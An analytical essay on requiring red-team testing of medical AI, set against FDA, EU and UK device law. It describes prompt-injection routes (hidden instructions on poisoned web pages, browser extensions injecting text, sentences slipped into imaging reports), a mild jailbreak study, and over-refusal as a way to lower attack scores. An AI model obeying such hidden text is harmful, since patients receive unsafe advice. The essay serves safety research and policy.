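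Healthy adults who trick a chatbot into giving them a fact can reasonably be held responsible for the result, since they could have found the same information with a search engine. That argument is weak for people in a mental health crisis, who are a large group of users. It also fails when the AI can take actions. If a jailbreak could get a prescription app to authorise a larger dose, the user would obtain something that a search engine can't supply.

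#### A poisoned web page

To increase sales, a company that sells a herbal remedy could publish a page that looks like an update to a medical guideline and recommends the remedy for morning sickness. It might add a line, invisible to human visitors, that instructs any AI reading the page to recommend the remedy too. The AI's advice could then hurt pregnant women who had never seen the page and had no reason to suspect a sales pitch.

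Lee, Jang and Choi also tested this route by placing a poisoned document among those the model read. Severely harmful answers were less common than with hostile instructions from the user, but the rate varied widely, from 1.6% for one general-purpose model to 64.1% for a small model trained on medical text. Medical training did not guarantee safety in larger models either, as Meditron 70B, a large medical model, gave severely harmful answers 53.1% of the time.

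These figures assume that the model has already fetched the bad page. For a patient to be hurt, three things have to happen, and the overall probability is the product of them:

> P(harm) = P(model reads the page) × P(unsafe answer, given that it does) × P(patient acts on it and is injured)

None of the experiments measures the first or last term. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot reads the page for one in 500 questions about morning sickness and follows it one time in ten. Then one answer in 5,000 would be unsafe, or 200 a year if the chatbot answered a million such questions. A tester who asked it 100 ordinary questions about morning sickness would very probably see nothing wrong.

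A bad web page can mislead people without any help from AI, but a person who visits the page can see that it belongs to a shop, and a chatbot's answer may leave that out. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that GPT-5.4 failed to mention a fabricated clinical claim in about half of its replies, and a bare assertion in 87% of them. Of the replies that didn't mention the assertion, 61% adopted the false answer. The shop's text passes through the model before it reaches the patient, so the model is both a weak point and a sensible place for a defence.

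The same reasoning applies to a hospital's AI assistant that reads letters from outside the hospital. Clusmann and colleagues point out that scans often arrive from other clinics, sometimes on an unprotected disc. The attacker would need more access than a web publisher does, and the motive is less obvious, though Clusmann and colleagues raise blackmail and political sabotage as possible motives.

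#### A compromised browser extension

Lee and colleagues designed their test of the flagship models around malicious code in the patient's browser, such as an extension that has turned malicious. The code adds hidden instructions to the patient's message before it leaves the computer, so the victim would be whoever uses that browser. Clusmann and colleagues mention the same route. The attacker might want to promote a product, blackmail a health company or hurt a particular person.

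One objection is that code that can alter the patient's question can usually alter the answer on the screen too. The attacker could delete the model's good advice and display "take thalidomide" instead, which would work every time, however robust the model. If so, the 14 successes in 15 runs measure a vulnerability that this attacker doesn't need, and testing the model beforehand would not protect patients from him.

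One reply, which isn't very strong, is that the model saves the attacker work by fitting the bad advice to the patient's symptoms and defending it when she asks questions. On GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the injected material kept appearing throughout the four turns of the conversation. But the attacker could instead have his own model answer the patient's messages and show her the result. That would also leave less evidence, because the hidden instructions would never reach the chatbot company's servers.

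A better reply is that an assistant may do more than display answers. It may also file notes in a patient's record, order drugs or change doses. An attacker could alter those actions by misleading the model, but not by rewriting the screen. Some attackers also control only the model's input. For instance, a plug-in that supplies a chatbot with drug information may be unable to change the display. The experiment is relevant to such systems because the models responded to the hostile text without any information about how it had reached them.

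For an ordinary chatbot that only produces text, though, the objection holds. The browser is the weak point, and the remedy is better control over extensions. Lee and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that flagship models would follow hostile medical text, but it does little to show that malicious extensions are a reason to test models.

#### Fraud by a billing party

If a hospital's AI reads an imaging clinic's reports and suggests what to do next, a sentence slipped into a report could make it recommend another scan. A clinic paid per scan would profit at the expense of whoever pays the bill. The patient may also be harmed by needless radiation, or by a chance finding that causes worry or leads to an operation.

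The nearest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tried to make models recommend unnecessary tests. Their attack raised the share of patients for whom GPT-4 recommended a CT scan from 49% to 90%, and an MRI scan from 25% to 89%. As with the drug combinations, the attacker wrote the model's instructions, which the clinic in the example can't do. A clinic that ran the AI itself could, but it would hardly need to, because it could order the scans anyway.

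This attacker is more plausible than the others because they stand to gain money. The people who wore masks to fool ID.me's face recognition were after unemployment benefits, and health care offers larger sums. But a fraudster can also record a symptom that the patient never had, and adversarial robustness doesn't protect a model from a false but ordinary medical history. The model is the weak point only when the trick depends on how it processes text, as with a hidden instruction that a human reviewer would have ignored or never seen.

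Some of this fraud would also fall outside clinical AI. An insurer's model used to approve or refuse claims doesn't diagnose or advise anyone, though a wrongly refused claim could delay treatment.

### Documented injuries

No patient was at risk in any of these experiments. The researchers used simulated conversations, exam questions or anonymised records, and Lee and colleagues describe their own browser attack as conceptual. The claim that attacks on medical AI could injure people is inferred from how models behave in tests, not from a documented injury.

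Incident records can make it seem that attacks have already hurt patients. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm from AI, includes the Korea JoongAng Daily article *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026). The article describes a simulation by Lee and colleagues, but someone counting database entries could easily mistake it for a case with a victim. The newspaper also overstated the result. It reported that the manipulation persisted in over 80% of cases for all three small models, but the paper gives 39% for one of them, Claude 3 Haiku.

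The FDA expected penetration tests of connected devices, such as insulin pumps, before anyone had documented a patient injury from a hacked device. A regulator that waited for a documented injury from a manipulated model before requiring robustness tests would be demanding more evidence of harm for AI than the FDA did for those devices.

An injury caused by an attack on medical AI would probably look like the result of an ordinary mistake, as would one caused by a tampered pump. To detect the attack, an investigator would need to know what input the model had received at the time. This difficulty isn't evidence that attacks have happened, and it leaves the frequency of real attacks unknown.

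### Attacks compared with ordinary mistakes

Models also produce bad advice when nobody attacks them. If ordinary mistakes hurt far more people than attacks do, money spent on adversarial testing might do more good elsewhere.

The experiments allow a rough comparison. Let u be the rate of bad answers without an attack and v the rate under attack. If someone attacks a share a of all conversations, the attacks add a × (v − u) bad answers per conversation, on top of the u that would occur anyway. The two sources of error are equal when:

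> a = u / (v − u)

| Experiment | Bad answers without an attack | Bad answers under attack | Share of uses attacked at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: GPT-4, dangerous drug combinations | 0.5% | 80.6% | 0.6% |
| Lee and colleagues: three small models, unsafe treatments | 3.7% | 94.4% | 4% |
| Clusmann and colleagues: GPT-4o, missed cancers | 22% | 89% | 33% |
| Zhou and colleagues: average of 11 configurations, wrong answers | 28.9% | 62.0% | 87% |

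Even the smallest of these shares, about one use in 160, would mean many hostile uses of a service with millions of users. Nobody has measured this share for medical conversations. Unless it is surprisingly high, ordinary mistakes cause more bad answers than attacks do, so a regulator with time for only one kind of test should begin by testing for ordinary mistakes.

The comparison could be off in either direction. Exam questions are a poor guide to what patients ask, and many wrong answers to them would hurt nobody. The ordinary rate also depends on how strictly one counts. In the last turn of Lee and colleagues' unattacked conversations about opioids, 10 of 36 answers (28%) repeated a recommendation that the researchers considered mildly inappropriate, compared with their main figure of 3.7%.

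But counting bad answers gives a minor error the same weight as a dangerous one. Ordinary mistakes vary in subject and seriousness, while an attacker can choose the most harmful one available and aim it at pregnant women or people on a particular drug. A single poisoned page or plug-in can also mislead many patients in the same way before anyone notices.

The balance between ordinary errors and attacks will also shift as models improve. If a model's ordinary error rate halves but the model is no harder to attack, about half as many attacks would cause as many errors as it makes on its own. GPT-4 seldom recommended dangerous drug combinations when it wasn't under attack, so a few attacks would double the number. Attacks therefore deserve the most attention in the products that do best on ordinary tests, which hospitals and patients have the most reason to trust.

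## When a general-purpose model that gives health advice counts as a medical device

A regulator can require adversarial testing before release only for products it has the authority to regulate. The FDA's authority over clinical AI comes mainly from device law, so the argument needs a fifth premise, that device law can apply to the products in question. This premise is easy to defend for UpDoc, which is already a cleared device, and much harder to defend for ChatGPT. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and it reached them without FDA review.

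US law defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended" for diagnosing disease or other conditions, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The intended use matters more than the object itself, so a torch sold to campers isn't a device even if a doctor uses it to look down a patient's throat.

### How a regulator establishes intent

The FDA doesn't have to accept a company's own account of what its product is for. Under its regulation on intended use, the agency can infer the company's objective intent from labels, advertising, statements by company representatives, and the product's design and distribution. It can also consider whether the company knows that customers use the product for a purpose it doesn't advertise. A disclaimer counts as evidence of intent, but other evidence can outweigh it.

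But a company's knowledge of how people use its product is only weak evidence of what it intends. The torch maker may know what doctors do with torches. In 2021 the FDA amended the regulation to say that it won't treat a company as intending a new use of a lawfully marketed device solely because the company knows that health care providers use it that way. Read literally, the amendment doesn't protect a chatbot that isn't already a lawfully marketed device, or advice to patients. But if knowledge were enough, all search engines would be devices, because their owners know that people look up symptoms.

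### Advice to clinicians

In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some software out of the device definition. One exemption covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about diagnosis, prevention or treatment. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, a software function must meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
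2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

A program that gives a doctor a ranked list of arthritis treatments, along with the guideline it is based on, can meet all four criteria. If it also analyzes the patient's X-ray, it fails the first. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the continuous readings from a glucose monitor count as a pattern. A program that supports urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning, and people under time pressure rely more on automated suggestions.

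After a comment period, the health secretary can remove a function from the exemption if the secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on interpreting the criteria on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. Previously, software that offered one recommendation instead of several generally failed the third criterion. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to use "enforcement discretion", which means the software is still legally a device but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against it. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

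*For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (Bornstein and Lopez, 2026) calls this the most important change to the decision support policy. It adds that the FDA no longer states that a risk score for a particular disease always counts as a specific diagnostic or treatment output. The National Law Review notes that urgency is no longer part of the third criterion but is still part of the fourth.

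The revision came without a public comment period, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for changes of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). They also observe that the FDA's commissioner presented the new policies as support for AI. They say neither policy specifically mentions AI, which is slightly too strong, because the decision support guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a maker might describe to users.

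Software that doesn't need a premarket submission isn't subject to section 524B or the FDA's questions about penetration tests. This could well apply to the assistant that summarises referral letters, since the FDA includes patient reports and summaries among its examples of exempt functions.

Yet a successful attack on that assistant would defeat the reason for the exemption. If hidden text makes the summary omit an allergy, the summary still looks complete, so the doctor has no particular reason to open the letter and can't review what was left out. A maker that relies on the fourth criterion should arguably have to show that hostile text can't easily cause such omissions, or at least display the original letter beside the summary.

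### Advice to patients

The exemption covers only advice to professionals. According to the FDA, software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device", and the 2026 revision did not change that position. This limit makes sense if the exemption depends on a trained person checking the reasoning.

But the FDA doesn't review everything it considers a device. It applies its older digital health policies to software for patients, including one on mobile medical apps. Under that policy, the agency doesn't enforce device rules against software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and suggest when to see a doctor. There is some argument for treating a chatbot that does the same job in conversation the same way, but it is weaker because a reviewer can't read every possible output of a chatbot, as they can with a checklist.

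By statute, software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to disease. The FDA's policy in *General Wellness* (2026) extends to low-risk products that connect healthy habits with a chronic disease. For example, an app can claim to track sleep and exercise because these "may help living well with anxiety", but a claim to treat an anxiety disorder takes it outside the policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, products that mention disease depend on the FDA's enforcement discretion, not on the statutory exclusion. The FDA could therefore regulate them more strictly without new legislation.

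The main change in January 2026 admitted some wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or similar values without piercing the skin. The maker must intend the numbers only for wellness and validate any that look like clinical measurements.

This policy is of little help to chatbots, because the FDA excludes products whose labelling, user interface or functionality includes diagnostic thresholds, treatment guidance or prompts for specific clinical action. A chatbot's answers are most of its interface. If it tells a user that a fasting glucose of 130 is in the diabetic range, it has named a disease and applied a threshold. The policy allows a message that a professional's evaluation may be helpful, as long as it doesn't name a condition or call the result abnormal. Within these limits, a chatbot could discuss sleep habits and healthy eating but could hardly explain a worrying blood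 test.

### What the FDA has left open

The FDA regulates generative AI products only if they meet the definition of a device, which does not depend on the technology used. An FDA executive summary from 2024 therefore refers to generative AI products that "may fall within" the agency's jurisdiction. A simple dose calculator can be a device, but a language model that schedules appointments is not, however advanced it is.

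In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledged that companies are using generative AI for many purposes in health care, "some or all of which" may not be a focus of its device oversight. The paper would have been a natural place to define when a chatbot counts as a device, but Covington points out that the agency did not say which features make a product a device or which ones it would leave alone.

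### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU law defines a medical device similarly but relies on a narrower range of evidence about intended purpose. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the intended purpose comes from the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and statements, and clinical evaluation. The regulation's definition of intended purpose doesn't mention what the manufacturer knows about actual use.

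According to the regulation's preamble, general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in health care. In *Brain Products* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that recording brain activity did not make a system a medical device if its manufacturer had not intended a medical purpose.

A consumer chatbot may therefore be easier to keep outside device law in Europe than in the United States. For software aimed at doctors, the opposite is true. The same court held in *Snitem* (2017) that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. By contrast, the FDA lists drug interaction warnings for clinicians among its examples of exempt software.

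The United Kingdom also starts from the maker's stated purpose. In a March 2023 blog post, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency said that a language model is likely to be a medical device if its developer builds, adapts or directs it towards medical purposes, or claims that people can use it for them. A general-purpose model whose developer makes no such claim is unlikely to be one.

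### Four uses of one company's models

OpenAI's products provide a test of these rules because the company offers similar models on very different terms.

| Product or use | United States | EU and Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with a disclaimer | Probably not a device, though its known use is evidence the other way | Probably not a device |
| Health in ChatGPT, connected to medical records | Arguably a device | Arguable, and a disclaimer carries more weight |
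| ChatGPT told by its user to act as a doctor | The instruction does not change its status | The instruction does not change its status |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Depends on the function, with many exempt | More likely to be a device when it informs decisions about a particular patient |

#### The ordinary chatbot

OpenAI's terms put much of the responsibility on the user. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes a rule against using OpenAI's services for tailored advice "that requires a license", such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

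People ask chatbots for health advice, and OpenAI publishes the number who do. It also trains its models specifically to handle health conversations better and works with hundreds of physicians to evaluate the answers. A regulator could cite all of this as evidence that OpenAI intended the model for medical use. But answering health questions well is also part of being a good general chatbot, so without a more specific medical claim, the FDA would have a difficult case.

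#### The health section

OpenAI introduced a separate health area to a small group of users in January 2026 and launched a wider version in the United States on 23 July. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* describes a service that can read medical records and data from Apple Health. Users can select a lab result to find out what it means and how it has changed. ChatGPT may also send updates unprompted, for example when new records arrive or it detects a trend. The same page includes a disclaimer that the service is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

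The functions go well beyond providing general medical information. The Cures Act also exempts software that stores and displays medical records, but not software that a company intends for interpreting laboratory results. Software without an exemption is a device only if it has a medical purpose, and OpenAI can argue that explaining a result to someone who already has a doctor is education rather than a medical purpose.

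That reply is harder to reconcile with what the company told reporters at the July launch. Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, said that its latest models recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Deciding who needs emergency care is triage, so she was in effect saying that the product does triage well. Under the FDA's regulation, such a statement by a company representative can help prove intended use.

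The FDA could reasonably argue that at least this function is a device. It might still choose not to enforce the rules, as with symptom checklists, and a court might accept OpenAI's disclaimer.

The product has also become harder to review one function at a time. Under its policy for products with several functions, the FDA assesses only the device function. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space whose health information never flowed back into other chats. By July, the company had found that more than 70% of its early users' health conversations took place outside that space. ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation, including one about restaurants.

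The January version was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and the July launch covered only the United States. OpenAI didn't give device law as the reason in its announcements, and privacy law could explain these limits just as well.

#### The chatbot as pretend doctor

If a user types, "You are an experienced cardiologist. Tell me whether to stop my blood thinner," the model may answer in character, but the user's instruction doesn't change what OpenAI intends the model to be used for. If it did, anyone could turn a word processor into a medical device by typing a prescription in it.

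In other cases, the company assigns the role itself. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app from the Hong Kong company Z APPs, offered a GPT-4 chatbot called "AI Doctor", with characters labelled as experts in different fields of medicine. The app also displayed a notice that it was no substitute for professional advice. The chatbot's name and characters are the company's own claims, so they count as evidence of a medical purpose in all three jurisdictions, despite the notice.

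The legal test also fits the safety problem worst when a user tells the model to play a doctor. Under device law, the answer depends on who made the medical claim, but a patient who gets dangerous advice about a blood thinner is in the same danger whether he or an app company wrote the instruction. A tester would want to know how easily the model drops its limits.

#### The hospital tool

OpenAI offers a product for clinical settings, ChatGPT for Healthcare. An OpenAI help page suggests that administrators and support teams use it to draft forms and letters, summarise information, coordinate care and standardise documents. Administrative work is outside the US device definition. If a doctor asks for treatment options and receives several with their sources, the function may meet all four decision support criteria. If OpenAI or the hospital offers the tool for interpreting scans, that function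 fails the first criterion.

Europe has no equivalent exemption, so a tool that summarises a patient's record for a treatment decision is more likely to count as a medical device there. In 2025, NHS England advised that software that writes notes from recorded consultations is likely to be a medical device if it uses generative AI for summarising.

### Judging a chatbot by what it does

If makers' claims are a poor guide to how people use chatbots, regulators could look at how the models behave instead. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether two models would stay within the decision support exemption when told to.

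The researchers tested 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was an unauthorised decision support tool in a doctor's office, and that it must not give specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in urgent cases. They then asked for preventive advice about a hypothetical patient, followed by help with one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. Finally, they tried a mild jailbreak, in which the user pleaded for help as an intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each sequence five times per model, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request.

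Both models' final answers on preventive care stayed within the rules. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like answers every time and Llama-3 did so 52% of the time. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance to the instructions made no difference to those overall rates. After the intern's plea, the results were:

| Instructions to the model | GPT-4, device-like answers | Llama-3, device-like answers |
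|---|---|---|
| The rules alone | 80% | 36% |
| The rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

So the jailbreak was mostly unnecessary. GPT-4 broke the rule more often when the researchers simply described the emergency.

The study is good evidence that a written instruction did not keep these models within a legal category, but weaker evidence that their answers were dangerous. Some device-like answers advised giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, which is what a bystander should do. Withholding that advice to comply with the researchers' rule might have resulted in the hypothetical patient's death.

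Weissman and colleagues say that all the suggestions were clinically appropriate, but their table lists aspirin among Llama-3's recommendations for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and doctors normally rule out bleeding in the brain before giving it for a stroke. The models are also two years old, and the researchers acknowledge that other ways of prompting might have worked better.

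In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, student fellow Quincy Martin and Harvard law student Alex Peile argue that ChatGPT Health is legally a medical device despite its disclaimer. OpenAI can expect people to describe a lingering cough to the chatbot instead of paying for an appointment. If the company leaves out safeguards that would stop the chatbot from diagnosing them, they argue, the omission is a design choice and therefore evidence of intended use. They add that people with little money have a strong incentive to believe a chatbot that tells them nothing is wrong.

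Stephen Gilbert and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about chatbots generally in their 2023 *Nature Medicine* article, "Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices".

Martin and Peile's argument is strongest where the company deliberately builds medical functions, such as explaining a laboratory result. If the argument depends only on missing safeguards, it would also apply to web search, which doesn't stop anyone from diagnosing a cough either. They also want the FDA to be required to act, which would be difficult to achieve through the courts. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

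### Information, access and unlimited uses

In January 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, put chatbots in roughly the same category as medical encyclopaedias, which describe diagnoses and treatments but which nobody expects the FDA to approve. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* reports that he said the agency would not shut down software "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google" over one inaccurate result, though he made an exception for major safety concerns.

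Makary's comparison is looser than the guidance the FDA issued the same day, under which recommendations to patients are a device function. His view may not remain the agency's for long, since Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner by August, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

American courts protect publishers of information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who became severely ill after relying on its mushroom guide. But the judges suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be treated differently. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

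The law is unsettled. A duty to test before release would be easier to defend for a chatbot that reads a patient's records and explains her results, which is closer to a consultation than to publishing. Requiring a company to get a regulator's permission before its chatbot could answer general medical questions would raise serious free speech objections.

A test requirement could delay access for patients who have no good alternative. Alexander told reporters that many Americans lack timely care and that an average appointment lasts less than 15 minutes. If the requirement kept a useful chatbot off the market for a year, some people would go without advice that could have sent them to hospital in time. However, people without a doctor also have nobody to catch a bad answer. Access is a good reason to keep tests quick and to avoid withdrawing products over minor faults, but a less convincing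 reason to require no test at all, particularly for companies that already pay physicians to test their products before launch.

The most serious practical difficulty is reviewing a product with unlimited uses. Reviewers can check whether an insulin calculator gives the right doses, but ChatGPT might be asked about insulin, a child's fever or a dog's medicine. It also has no obvious predicate for a 510(k).

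Weissman and colleagues discuss two ways to address this. The FDA could create an authorisation for "generalized" decision support, without a specific indication, or it could assess the company instead of each product. They concede that nobody knows the best way to evaluate such a broad device, and that assessing a company gives uncertain guarantees about its products. A narrower approach would be to review only the functions a company promotes, such as interpreting laboratory results or advising on emergency care. This would miss many conversations, but it would give reviewers specific functions to test.

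As a claim about legal power, the fifth premise is sound for UpDoc and apps sold as AI doctors, plausible for parts of Health in ChatGPT, and doubtful for a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims about it. In the United States, the power is of little use unless the FDA exercises it, and the FDA has not done so for consumer chatbots.

### Other laws that could require a test

Consumer protection law applies whether or not a model counts as a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it expects companies to have scientific evidence for health claims before making them. It has already applied the same idea to DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's output was as good as a human lawyer's, and the resulting order bars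 such claims without evidence.

OpenAI would need evidence for its 99% figure for emergency advice on the same principle. But this duty covers only the claims a company makes, so a company that claimed nothing about resistance to manipulation would not need evidence of it. The FTC's rule for financial institutions is a better model for a general duty. It requires a penetration test every year unless the institution monitors its systems continuously. The FTC wrote that rule under a financial privacy statute, and Congress would probably have to pass a comparable statute for health chatbots.

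State attorneys general can bring similar cases. The privacy organisation EPIC reports in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and caused other harms.

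A private lawsuit comes closer to making safety testing a precondition. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, says he delayed treatment for life-threatening blood clots in his lungs because of ChatGPT's advice (Hansen, *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). Fierce Healthcare reports that he and his lawyers have asked the court to stop ChatGPT Health from operating until independent evaluators find it safe. If they won, the court would impose a safety test on a product that the FDA has never reviewed. However, the order would apply to only one company, and the test would not have to include deliberate attacks.

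Lawsuits also arrive late. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that when a family sued OpenAI over an overdose, the company replied that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. A court can award damages for what an old model did, but users may learn little about the current one from the finding.

Martin and Peile count more than 200 state AI statutes across 48 states, mostly narrow laws about transparency, consumer protection and children. A few concern health advice or testing. California prohibits AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. Texas offers a defence to companies that discover a violation of its AI law through their own testing, including red teaming, but the law does not require that testing.

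Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots is a closer precedent for requiring adversarial testing. It gives a supplier a defence against certain claims if, among other steps, the supplier adopts and follows a policy of testing the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The tests must aim to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. A legislature could extend that wording to cover medical advice and testing with hostile inputs. Any such law would face some political risk, because President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that authorises the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

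In the European Union, general AI law already requires adversarial testing of the largest models for systemic risks, though not for ordinary medical errors. The Cyber Resilience Act could fill some of the gap. From 11 December 2027, it will require makers of products with digital elements to run effective and regular security tests on them. The Act exempts products covered by the Medical Device Regulation, so it would apply to a chatbot app only if the app were not a medical device. Prompt injection fits the Act's concept of a security weakness fairly well, but a patient persuading a chatbot to recommend too many tablets probably doesn't.

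## What a test before release can and cannot establish

The legal power to require a test is worth using only if the test does some good. The argument's sixth premise is that attacking clinical AI before release would reduce the risk to patients at an acceptable cost. Whether that is true depends heavily on what the maker would have to show, and "mandatory red-team evaluation", the phrase Lee and colleagues used, could mean at least four different things.

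### Four meanings of "precondition"

Take the assistant that summarises referral letters. A regulator could make its release depend on any of these:

| Precondition | What the maker would have to do |
|---|---|
| Pass mark | Show that attacks produce unsafe summaries less than, say, 1% of the time |
| Test and repair | Have competent people attack the assistant, then fix what they find or justify leaving it |
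| Disclosure | Publish the results, good or bad |
| Process | Show that it has the staff and procedures to find and fix weaknesses |

A product can satisfy one requirement and fail another. If attacks succeed 3% of the time, the assistant misses the pass mark, but its maker could still publish that result. A company could also have an excellent security team that has never attacked this product.

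Device security today relies mostly on secure processes and on testing and repair. Section 524B calls for the processes, and the FDA's guidance adds penetration testing and an account of what the maker did about each finding. An insulin pump does not have to withstand a set share of attacks, such as 95%. Reviewers judge each flaw separately, by whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the public sees little of this process.

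Under the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, makers would set acceptance criteria before testing, which is a move towards pass marks. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's model for this approach is the training and licensing of doctors, which also includes public reporting. Requiring public reporting for clinical AI would be a step towards disclosure.

### The case for a gate

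A regulator such as the FDA has the most influence over a company before the product is on sale, because it can hold up the review until the company answers its questions. Once the product is in use, the regulator has to notice a problem, gather evidence and act against something patients may already rely on.

Testing early also lets the maker correct faults before anyone is exposed to them. This argument is strongest for hardware, such as the infusion pumps that Fresenius Kabi could not repair with software alone. A company can change a cloud-based assistant overnight, but some decisions are hard to reverse once hospitals have organised their work around the product. These include whether the model's output goes through fixed rules before it reaches a patient, and whether the model reads web pages that anyone can edit.

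Some evidence suggests that finding a weakness leads to useful repairs. After Sakib and colleagues saw how easily false notes misled their medical systems, they added a separate check against the patient's symptoms and test results, and the attack's success rate on exam questions fell from 22–61% to 4–7%. But Nasr and colleagues broke defences whose designers had reported near-perfect results. A repair therefore needs to be tested with a new attack designed to defeat it, and a rule that only required the maker to fix the problem would not ensure this.

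A common test could also give reviewers evidence they can compare. Innolitics reports that the FDA is considering shared benchmarks, so that sponsors would all use the same test instead of each writing their own. Scores from adversarial tests would be comparable only if testers used the same definition of an unsafe output and put similar effort into their attacks.

Companies may have little incentive to pay for safety that customers can't see. Suppose two companies sell referral-letter assistants, and one spends heavily on making its product resist hidden instructions. Both products look the same in a demonstration, but the safer one costs more. Hospitals will tend to buy the cheaper one unless a required test before release makes both companies do this work, or published results let buyers tell the products apart.

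### Attackers adapt and models change

A clean test result cannot prove that a product is safe, because real attackers come after the test and can study the finished product for as long as they like. That is a poor reason not to test, since the same is true of every penetration test of a medical pump. Testing removes the weaknesses that are easiest to find, which matters if most attackers are fraudsters and marketers with limited patience. Attackers' freedom to study the product also suggests that a requirement should specify testing by people or programs that adapt their attacks, since a fixed list of attacks finds much less.

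The product also changes after testing. Innolitics calls a premarket study a snapshot of one model version and one test population, frozen months before launch. If the manufacturer replaces the model in March, a January result describes a version patients no longer use.

The obvious response is to test again after each change. US law already provides for this through the predetermined change control plan, which lists agreed changes and the tests each must pass. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the plan must be in the first marketing submission, so companies need to start writing it while they design the product.

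For the referral-letter assistant, a plan might allow yearly retraining if the new model is no easier to attack than the old one. A large rise in the attack success rate is practical to detect. With about 320 independent attempts on each version, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 8%. Detecting a much smaller rise would take thousands of attempts.

A list of attacks agreed in 2026 would be badly out of date by 2028, though. It would be better for the plan to specify the testing method and the amount of effort, for instance the old attacks plus a week in which two testers may try anything they like.

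Plans work less well when somebody else changes the model. A company that builds on another firm's foundation model may not know when that firm has updated it. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate advance notice of updates and version pinning, which keeps them on one version until they choose to switch. In 2024 it also proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes.

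The FDA is considering controls that range from a record in the maker's own quality system to FDA authorisation before a change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter. Requiring authorisation first could harm security by delaying urgent fixes. If a poisoned web page is misleading patients, the company should be able to block it immediately. A sensible plan would let companies make urgent defensive changes at once and require the full test soon afterwards.

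### What a score can hide

Public tests become less useful as developers train on them, on purpose or by accident. The discussion paper calls this contamination and lists two other problems: saturation, when every product scores near the top, and test cases that don't represent real use.

Contamination is a little less damaging for attacks than for medical exam questions. A model that has memorised an exam answer may know no more medicine than before, whereas a model that has learned to resist a published attack is safer against that attack. Its score still overstates how well it would resist a new one. Testers can keep some attacks secret or write new ones for each product, but both make it harder for outsiders to check the result, and writing new attacks also makes products harder to compare.

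Over-refusal is a more serious problem, because the easiest way to lower an attack success rate is to answer fewer questions. Imagine two versions of a diabetes chatbot that receives 100,000 legitimate questions and 50 attacks a month:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
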